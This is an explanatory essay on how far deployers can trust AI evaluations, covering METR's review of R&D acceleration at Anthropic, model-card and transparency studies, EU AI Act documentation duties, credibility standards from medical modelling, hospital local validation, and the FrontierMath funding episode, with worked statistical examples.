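A few weeks after the system card came out, METR published a much deeper review of how fast AI was developing inside Anthropic. Its researchers had worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, with access to internal data and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

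Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her comment alongside METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

This doesn't prove that the September verdict was wrong. Anthropic had denied a sustained doubling that was due to AI, while METR's 1.9 covers acceleration from every cause. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). One simple way to apply that share is to take 80% of the extra speed:

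1 + 0.80 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

That is below 2, but if the total were 3 instead of 1.9, the figure would be 2.6. A yes-or-no verdict on whether there was a doubling doesn't show how close the estimate is to the threshold or how uncertain it is.

The choice of models also affected the estimate. The system card for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR said its figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. An outsider who made the same calculation with only released models would have found less acceleration.

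METR also pointed out weaknesses in its estimate. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers can't examine most of the evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

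Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy, but he didn't say in the reply whether the company had crossed the threshold.

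### Do the reports support their verdicts?

Outsiders can't judge an evaluation result if the developer doesn't describe the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard because reports of chemical and biological evaluations often contain too little information for others to vouch for the evaluations' quality. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess a published report.

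*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025. Those reports came out before the standard, so gaps in them don't show that the developers ignored it. Several developers also share details privately with government AI institutes, so a test may be well documented even if its public report is thin, but deployers usually have only the public report.

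A developer could satisfy all 28 STREAM criteria and still report a weak test, such as 30 attempts with a poor harness, but a specialist could then see that the harness was poor. The first version of STREAM also covers only benchmark evaluations in chemistry and biology, so it offers little help with a verdict such as "low" risk of misalignment.

Some critics think developers have begun to rely on judgement because the tests have become too easy for their models. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out the next level of danger in autonomous research, and went ahead partly on the basis of a staff survey. Five months later, he complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

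Saturation is a bigger problem for dangerous-capability tests than for ordinary leaderboards. A test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability can't do so if the model passes every task. The model may still lack the ability, because the test may be easier than the real task, but the developer needs other evidence to show this. A survey of employees can provide some, though they work for the company that wants to release the model.

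Mowshowitz reviews these documents from the outside and can't check the underlying data. He also agreed that Anthropic could release Opus 4.6 at the safety level it had chosen, and thought other developers' procedures were worse. So a reader can share his criticism of the evidence without expecting the model to be dangerous.

METR has reviewed developers' arguments as well as tested their models. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions reviewing Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk and advising on OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss-120b. Reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning that more testing would miss.

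### When tests exaggerate the danger

A high score on a dangerous-capability test can also make a model look more harmful than it would be in practice. Leading language models have outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But someone who wants to misuse a model has to ask it useful questions, recognise good advice and carry out the laboratory work themselves.

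*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested whether access to language models helped 153 novices complete biology tasks in a laboratory. Of those who could use models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who couldn't. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and people independent of the study judged the results. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and many had ten participants or fewer.

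If the two groups were about the same size, these percentages represent roughly four people in one group and five in the other. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points worse with a model to 7 points better. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but the models could still have doubled the share who finished. It doesn't prove that language models don't help, just as 30 failures don't prove that the success rate is zero.

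Time horizons may overstate practical ability too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. He thinks benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He used little data from Anthropic because it hadn't published comparable figures, so his argument may fit Anthropic's models better or worse.

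The laboratory trial is also limited by the age of its models. A deployer could reasonably use it to question whether a high score on a written biology test means that novices can do dangerous laboratory work. But it doesn't show what a novice could do with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released more than a year after the models in the trial and treats as able to help with known weapons.

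## Does documentation bring trust closer to the evidence?

AI companies usually publish their verdicts and scores in their own documents. A model card describes a model's intended use, test results and limits, and a system card does the same for a model together with its safeguards and surrounding software. With a good card, a deployer could work out how closely the tests resemble its own work, how uncertain the results are, and where the developer has already seen the model fail.

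Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. They wanted developers to report an overall figure and separate results for different groups of people and conditions. In the same year, Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed "factsheets" for AI services, based on suppliers' declarations that other products meet a standard.

Separate results can change a buyer's expectations a good deal. Take the model that got 82% of 200 pension questions right. Suppose its card shows that 160 of the questions were about ordinary rules, of which it got 90% right, and 40 were about pension transfers, of which it got only 50% right. A company whose employees ask about transfers half the time should expect it to get

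0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 70%

of answers right. Since only 40 questions tested transfers, that estimate has a 95% margin of about 8 points either way. The company would also know to have someone check the answers about transfers. If the card gave only the 82%, the company could work out none of this.

### What do model cards leave out?

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most people who downloaded a model could read something about it. They were much more likely to learn how the developer had trained it than how well it worked:

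| Section of the card | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections presented performance figures, and these sections appeared in about 4% of all cards. The true share of cards with results is probably higher, because the researchers used software to find each section and its themes, and it could have missed results that developers put elsewhere. The results they found were usually averages over a whole test set, which would hide a weakness like the one on pension transfers.

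A more recent study found more complete model cards. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face cards included evaluation metrics, and about 60 described uses for which the model wasn't suitable. Developers may have become better at documenting their models, but the two studies chose and scored cards differently, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure the improvement.

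Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so the model cards there are weak evidence about the companies that supply banks and hospitals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of the larger developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

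The 13 companies averaged about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Much of this fall may come from changes to the index, because 55 indicators were new and only nine had stayed the same. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, also mentions a higher bar for several indicators. The mix of companies changed too, and only seven of the 13 prepared their own reports, compared with 14 companies the year before. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

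The total score matters less to a deployer than what the companies disclosed about their tests. Most companies published results, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues counted a test as reproducible only if the company had released its code and prompts. They found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so deployers couldn't tell how much this overlap had inflated the results.

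A high transparency score doesn't mean that a model is good, as the Brazilian magazine Exame points out in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). A company can earn some points by disclosing that it lacks a piece of information and naming the firm that has it. IBM's score of 95 is a reason to expect useful documents, but the insurer still has to read them to find out whether the model suits its claims.

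Buyers who can't see how a company built its model often have to judge it by its documentation and by how it performs for them, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). If the documentation is thin, they have to rely more on their own testing.

### Cards depend on the tests they quote

A developer can describe its model carefully and still rely on a poorly documented benchmark. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. The makers of 14 benchmarks had neither tested the same model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty. The makers of 17 provided no easy way to reproduce the original results, and the makers of another four provided a way to reproduce only some of them.

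MMLU scored lowest, at 5.5 out of 15, while GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Developers have reported results on both without mentioning this difference, and a procurement officer could easily give the two equal weight. However, the assessment weights all 46 practices equally and doesn't cover whether a test measures what it should, so a well-documented benchmark can still be a bad guide to insurance work.

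Some important results don't appear in developers' documents at all. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rated how much detail developers' own reports and third-party evaluations gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy, and whether a model works less well for some groups of people. Scores ranged from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

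This comparison may make independent evaluators look better than they are. The researchers found third-party work by searching for studies of these seven topics, so nearly every study they found was bound to contain some results. Developers' release reports cover much more and scored zero on each topic they omitted. The ratings also measure how much detail the reports gave, and a detailed evaluation may still be poor. But 0.77 is still low, and an insurer that wants to know whether a model misreads some customer groups' forms more often than others' will rarely find the answer in the developer's report.

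### More trust or better trust?

A card can make people trust a system more without helping them judge it better. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and buyers who know nothing about either expect both to be right 75% of the time. They are off by 15 points on each. After reading two professional-looking cards, they expect 85% from both. They are now off by 5 points on the good system and 25 on the weak one, which still averages 15. Their trust has risen by 10 points but is no better calibrated. Cards that led them to expect 85% from the good system and 65% from the weak one would cut the average error to 5 points.

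Liang and colleagues tested whether adding a model card changes how often people download a model. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or only a very short one. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a card for each, averaging about 600 words. The researchers added 26 cards in one week and 16 the next, then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models.

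In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 11% to 48%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the first batch, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. If the batches are independent, the difference between the two increases is about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have reduced downloads after the first batch, but this is not very convincing because the holiday, on November 24, fell within the three weeks after each batch.

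Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that the cards improved people's judgement. People may have downloaded a model because the card explained how to run it. Better calibrated trust should raise downloads more for good models than for weak ones, but the researchers didn't check whether this happened.

### When people learn about a system's limits

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* comes closer to answering this question because it compares people's trust with a system's performance. The study showed 418 lay people in the UK 15 predictions each about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer. For each prediction, participants rated their trust and estimated its accuracy on scales from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus.

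Before they started, one group read only basic information about the system. Three other groups also saw examples of its predictions. One saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and one saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot even though the lesion was the same. The researchers expected this warning to bring people's trust closest to the system's performance.

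The results were mostly null. Once the researchers controlled for differences such as how readily participants trust AI in general, the warning had no significant effect on overall trust. Whether people had seen confident or unconfident examples also made no difference to overall trust.

The groups differed most clearly in their ratings of individual predictions. The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the system's performance, such as its accuracy. The group that saw the warning and the group with basic information differed significantly in calibration on three of the six measures for trust, and on four for estimated accuracy. The researchers describe these differences as inconsistent.

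Those differences may not be due to the warning, because the people who saw it also saw two examples, which the basic group did not. A fairer comparison is with the people who saw one example of each kind but no warning, and the researchers report no significant difference between those two groups.

The particular 15 cases that people saw seemed to matter much more than the information they got beforehand. The cases explained 31% of the variation in how well trust in individual predictions was calibrated, while the information added only about 3%. But some of that 31% is arithmetic, because someone who rates every prediction at 70 looks well calibrated after cases on which the system was 70% accurate and badly calibrated after cases on which it was 50% accurate. The choice of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, so people may have noticed less about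 the system's performance than the 31% suggests.

The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved with experience. This isn't surprising, since participants didn't know the correct diagnoses and couldn't learn directly from the system's mistakes. The researchers' models of how calibration changed over the 15 cases also didn't produce reliable results.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about cards. Procurement staff have more time than these participants did and can ask the seller questions. The warning that a blurred photograph can change a prediction was also hard to use, because it didn't include how often this happens. A claims manager could do more with a card that showed accuracy falling from 95% on clear scans to 70% on blurred ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a card improves calibration.

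Interactive model cards might help by letting people try a model while they read about it. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people, including analysts without training in machine learning, who used standard or interactive cards. They concluded that carefully designed interactive features can support such analysts, but didn't measure whether people's trust matched the model's accuracy. Typing in three sentences may show someone that a model can't handle insurance terms, but it isn't enough to estimate how often the model is right.

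### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act will make some of this information compulsory. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state that level and how they measured it in the same instructions. Neither article explicitly requires a margin of error.

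These duties now start in December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list includes pricing life and health insurance, but a system that only fills out claim forms probably isn't high-risk, so the insurer may not be entitled to these instructions.

Article 53 covers general-purpose models such as Astra and has applied since August 2025. Developers have to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, and it has to explain what the model can and can't do. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the technical requirements for integrating it, and information about its data. The list doesn't include benchmark scores or error rates. Developers do have to record their evaluation results,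 but in separate documentation that regulators can request.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, which can't build the trust and accountability that public disclosure can. The report examines what 13 developers publish about the effects of their models after release and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Private disclosure can still help a deployer if regulators act on what they read, but the deployer can't use it to compare two models.

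In the United States, the health department adopted a more detailed rule for prediction tools in certified health-records software. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for the tools they supply, including a tool's intended use, the uses to avoid, and how well it performed on outside data. A hospital could have seen from information like this that Epic's first sepsis figures might not hold on its own wards. But in December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement, so hospitals may stop receiving this information.

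### Is a seller's document worth anything?

Developers choose which tests to run and largely decide what to include in their cards. A long, careful-looking card may therefore make a product seem more credible even though the buyer still has only the developer's word. Liang and colleagues point out that model cards, unlike scientific papers, aren't peer reviewed. In the hotel review experiment, even a stated accuracy of 50% made people follow a classifier more often. If such a poor figure can increase people's reliance on a system, a 200-page system card might too, though this is a guess.

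Developers have admitted that commercial motives affect what they test. Reuel and colleagues asked ten people from organisations that build models how they report social impacts. One said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the comment is consistent with the low scores for developers' reports.

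These documents do at least give other people a claim to check. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's claim, and the FTC could challenge Workado's, because both companies had published a figure. A company that expects such scrutiny has a reason to be careful about what it writes.

This defence works only if the claim is specific enough to be proved wrong. Nobody can disprove a card's claim that a model "performs well on insurance documents". Suppose the card instead states that the model filled out 94% of 2,000 scanned motor claims without an error. If the insurer tried the model on 200 similar forms, about 188 should be right, and a result between 181 and 195 would be unremarkable. If only 170 were right, either the claim was wrong or the insurer's forms weren't as similar as they looked.

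The threat of being caught can also lead companies to publish less. One developer said in an interview that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". If regulators punish false claims but allow silence, a cautious company may replace its error rates with vague assurances. Articles 13 and 15 should make this harder for high-risk systems, because providers will have to declare a level of accuracy. Providers will still have some choice about how they measure it, and could pick a test that gives an accurate figure of little use to the buyer.

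A buyer with enough bargaining power can demand more than the law requires. The insurer could write the 94% figure into its contract, specify which forms count and who decides whether one is correct, and agree with the seller on what happens if the system falls short. A seller that believes its figure has little reason to refuse, unless it doubts that the insurer's forms are like the ones it tested the system on.

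## Does independent or local validation settle the matter?

An insurer that doubts a seller's 94% figure can test the system on its own forms or ask an independent body to test it. Either test can show that the figure is wrong, but how much a good result should reassure the insurer depends on how it plans to use the system. People who build computer models for medicine and spaceflight have developed rules for judging this.

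### Credible for what?

Modellers separate three checks. *Credible practice of modeling and simulation in healthcare* (Erdemir, Mulugeta and colleagues, 2020) defines verification as checking that the software solves the model's equations correctly, and validation as checking how closely the model matches the real world for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification is estimating how far the answer could be off because of variable data, assumptions and numerical methods. With a model of an artificial hip, engineers would verify that the program calculates stresses correctly and validate its predictions against real implants loaded in a laboratory. To quantify the uncertainty, they would give a range for the load at which an implant breaks.

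The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for medical-device models, in 2018. Engineers who follow it first write down the question they have to answer and the model's part in answering it, which is called the context of use. Then they rate the risk of relying on the model, which is higher if the model carries more weight relative to other evidence or if a wrong decision would do serious harm. They use that rating to decide how much testing the model needs. For example, a model needs less testing if it supports a doctor who also has scans and an examination than if it makes the diagnosis alone.

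The insurer could reason about Astra in the same way. If a handler checks every form, a mistake wastes a few minutes, but if a completed form triggers a payment automatically, the insurer needs much better evidence than a score of 72.6% on OSWorld.

V&V 40 has no scoring system and no cut-off to tell engineers when they have enough evidence that a model is credible, according to *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology* (2023), a review of credibility standards. NASA staff, by contrast, rate a result from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including validation, the quality of the input data and the experience of the people involved, and use the lowest score as the overall rating. A result with seven 4s and a 1 for validation rates 1, although its average is 3.6. A buyer who averages an AI model's benchmark scores loses this protection, because a high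 score on one test can hide a low score on another.

NASA developed its standards after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its seven crew in 2003. Debris had damaged the shuttle's heat shield during take-off. Engineers assessed the damage partly by using a model far outside its intended context, and wrongly concluded that the shuttle could return safely. The report to management didn't quantify the uncertainty, so decision-makers couldn't see how weak the evidence was.

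Erdemir and colleagues wrote ten rules for models in healthcare. They tell modellers to define the context, use data and tests that suit it, list the limitations, track versions, document and share the work, get independent reviews, compare competing implementations, and follow standards. The reviewers should include users as well as developers.

The committee behind the rules began with 26 proposals and asked three teams to pick ten each. One team leaned towards mathematics, one towards the end use of models, and one towards standards and regulation. The teams chose different priorities, which is slight evidence that makers and users want different things from a model before they trust it, though each team included people from several disciplines.

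Patterson and Whelan (2017), in *A framework to establish credibility of computational models in biology*, define credibility as people's willingness to trust a model's predictions. By that definition, a bad model can be credible if enough people believe it. To guide the choice of evidence, they sort models into a three-by-three matrix by testability and epistemic foundation, which is roughly how well established the knowledge behind the model is. They propose different validation approaches for testable models, untestable models and those in between.

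The matrix is useful for thinking about AI. A language model that fills out forms has a weak foundation, because no established theory predicts which forms it will get wrong, but it is easy to test. A claim that the same model can't help anyone build a weapon has an equally weak foundation and is very hard to test. People have the least basis for judgment when the foundation is weak and testing is hard, so a developer's verdict in such cases deserves more doubt than the developer's score on an ordinary task.

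### What carries over to general-purpose AI?

The idea of a context of use carries over best. Pathmanathan and Gray, two scientists at the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, discuss models of the heart's electrical activity in *Validation and Trustworthiness of Multiscale Models of Cardiac Electrophysiology* (2018). Researchers often publish a model of a heart cell without a particular use in mind, then show that it matches some experiments. Pathmanathan and Gray argue that calling such a model "validated" is unjustified, because the use determines how close the match has to be. A model good enough for exploring how an irregular heartbeat starts may not be good enough for choosing a patient's treatment.

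They call this kind of evidence "general validation evidence" and distinguish it from tests designed for one particular use. A benchmark score is general evidence, while a pilot on the insurer's own forms tests a particular use. The score has some value, but no improvement to OSWorld would make it a test of claims handling.

The distinction between calibration and validation also applies to AI evaluation. Modellers calibrate a model by adjusting it until it fits known data. A good fit is some evidence for the model, especially if the model is simple and the data are complicated, but a correct prediction about new data is stronger evidence. A language model that has seen the test questions in training has in effect been calibrated on them, and its developer may not know this.

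Other parts of the framework don't transfer well to language models. Scientists can examine the equations behind a heart model and measure some of its inputs separately, which gives them a reason for confidence before anyone tests the finished model. A language model contains no equations for insurance claims. The insurer's engineers can check that the harness sends the whole form and records the answer correctly, but they have no mathematical theory of claims handling to verify the software against.

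A general-purpose model also has too many uses to validate one by one. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that hospitals using AI in 2025 applied it to about nine of 16 listed tasks on average. The most common task was drafting notes from recorded conversations with patients. Testing those notes provides little evidence about whether a hospital should let AI write discharge summaries, even if the same language model does both.

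Musuamba, Skottheim Rusten and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scientific and regulatory evaluation of mechanistic in silico drug and disease models* that the standard of evidence should depend on the question, the context of use and the risk, not on whether the model comes from a company, a university or a hospital. Applied to AI, this means that a hospital using a model for a given decision needs the same evidence whether it built the model or bought it, although that evidence is usually much harder to get for a model it bought.

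### Which hospitals test on their own patients?

American hospitals provide the best figures on local validation. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals, of which 65% used predictive models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 61% of the hospitals using models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias.

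Some of the other 39% of hospitals had probably tested at least a few of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey and found that 80% of hospitals had tested at least some of their models for accuracy in 2023, while 63% had tested all or most. The 61% is close to the second figure, so it seems to describe hospitals that had tested all or most of their models.

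By 2024, 82% had tested at least some models for accuracy and 74% for bias. The shares that had tested all or most were 71% and 57%. Only about 3% said their hospital hadn't tested for accuracy, and the other 15% didn't know. That 15% is worrying because the respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology.

The improvement was uneven. These figures for accuracy appear to count hospitals that had tested all or most of their models:

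| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Uses the leading vendor's records software | 69% | 80% |
| Uses another vendor's | 53% | 52% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 59% |
| All others | 63% | 74% |

The gap between independent hospitals and those in a larger system grew from 22 points to 35. Rural and government-owned hospitals also lagged.

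Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that relied on their records vendor. Nong and colleagues think this is probably because building and testing a model require similar skills. The survey therefore can't show whether a hospital that doesn't test its vendor's model trusts the vendor or has doubts but nobody to look into them.

The surveys also do not show how good the tests were. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and they reported on their own testing. They could count tests on data from anywhere in their health system, so a hospital could report testing even if none of the data came from its own patients.

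Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools. For one tool, which warns that a patient is getting worse, the AUC for surgical patients ranged from 72% to 85% across seven hospitals in the same system. Each hospital had more than 10,000 admissions in the analysis, so chance can't explain the spread. A test at the hospital with the highest AUC would have misled a manager at the hospital with the lowest.

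Outside tests didn't always contradict the vendor. Across all the studies, the warning tool had an average AUC of 79%, almost the same as the 80% from Epic's own sites. For predicting hospital readmission, the averages were 70% and 73%. The gap was much wider for a tool that estimates the risk of death, with 76% in outside studies and 89% at Epic's sites. But two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients, and the AUC was 82% in the third, which covered older adults more generally.

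Epic's sepsis tool, covered earlier, fell short of the company's figures, but its warning tool did not. A hospital that used either result to judge all of Epic's figures would have been wrong about the other tool.

### What 100 local cases can show

Suppose a seller claims that its system is 90% accurate, and the insurer tries it on 100 of its own claims. It gets 80 right. The standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04,

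so the 95% interval is about 72% to 88%. The insurer can reject the claimed 90%, at least for claims like these. A system that was really 90% accurate would get 80 or fewer right only about once in 500 such tests.

The insurer can't tell from the same result whether the true figure is 80% or 85%. A system that was 85% accurate would get 80 or fewer right about 11% of the time. With 80% correct, the insurer would need roughly 250 cases to shrink the margin to five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a system sold as 85% accurate was really 80% accurate, it would need about 430 cases.

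These numbers assume that the 100 claims are a random sample. If a handler chose them because they looked tricky, the 80% is too low for ordinary work. They also assume that the people marking the answers are always right. Say the system really is 90% accurate, but the insurer's answer key is wrong for one claim in ten. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated and never happen to match, the system will agree with the key only

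0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

of the time. The insurer would reject a true claim because of its own mistakes. The radiology managers faced this problem when they compared tools with a single colleague's judgement. A second person should therefore check the 20 "wrong" answers before anyone complains to the seller.

A sample of 100 patients is even less informative when the condition is rare. If 5% of patients have the condition, the sample will contain about five of them. A model that catches four of the five has a sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. The hospital would need around 2,000 patients to get 100 with the condition. A critical access hospital has fewer than 25 beds and may take years to see that many, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model. Telling such hospitals to validate locally doesn't help them much. They could pool their results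 with similar hospitals, although the results from the seven hospitals above show that the average may not reflect how the model performs at any one of them.

Local validation works best for catching large errors. It is much less useful for choosing between two decent products, and last year's results may not apply after a product is updated.

### What independent evaluators need

A deployer that can't run a good test may prefer to rely on an outside evaluator. The evaluator needs access to the model, enough time, and the freedom to publish what it finds. In cases described earlier, evaluators had too little access to Thomson Reuters's legal research tool, too little time with Claude Opus 5.5, and too little freedom to publish what they found about GPT-5.6 Sol.

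Someone also has to pay for independent validation. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI created with outside mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians hadn't known about its role.

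Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set to check the results.

A held-back set protects better than a promise because an outsider can compare a model's score on the problems the developer had seen with its score on those it hadn't. But Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to only 50 problems. If a model solves 25% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the comparison would detect only a large advantage on the problems the developer had seen.

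In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and scored it at about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model was not the one from December, and Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Epoch published a figure that was awkward for OpenAI, its funder, which is a reason to trust Epoch. A deployer who had heard only about the funding might have dismissed both results.

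Developers have since promised outsiders more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators have better grounds for their conclusions, but deployers who read their reports may not get any more evidence to check. METR's review of Anthropic, which was heavily redacted, gives some idea of what deployers can expect.

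Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An auditor can also confirm that a company followed its own procedures without checking its benchmark scores, so a procurement officer who reads "externally audited" needs to find out what the auditor examined.

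Auditors may need checking too. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment could expose an auditor with a bad record, but it wouldn't make difficult tests easier to run.

### Does validation change trust or only move it?

When an independent evaluator confirms a developer's figure, the deployer has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. Whether that is an improvement depends on how likely the evaluator would have been to confirm an inaccurate figure.

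Suppose 30% of sellers' accuracy claims are too high. One evaluator confirms every sound claim and only 20% of the inflated ones. After this evaluator has confirmed a claim, the chance that it is inflated falls from 30% to

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 8%.

A second evaluator depends on the seller for money and access, and confirms 80% of the inflated claims. Its approval lowers the chance that a claim is inflated only to about 26%. Both evaluators may publish equally impressive reports, and a buyer can't tell them apart from one confirmation. A record of the figures that an evaluator refused to confirm would help the buyer more.

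There is little evidence on whether validation changes what deployers believe. Erdemir and colleagues describe how researchers who built models for medicine responded to substantial scepticism from clinicians by developing guidelines. Government agencies have since written the ten rules into their calls for funding, which gives researchers a reason to follow them but doesn't show that clinicians became less sceptical. The clinicians surveyed about computer models put their own experience ahead of a regulator's approval. The hospital surveys record who tested a model, but not whether a bad result led anyone to stop using it.

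Local validation also changes whom users have to trust. In 2024, 66% of hospitals that used predictive AI made a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it, and 74% named more than one responsible group. A doctor who never saw the test has to trust the committee instead of the vendor. But the committee tested the model on patients like hers, earns nothing from its sale, and works in the same organisation. If the model's alarms seem wrong, she can ask the committee's members which patients they tested it on and when, and they can run the test again.
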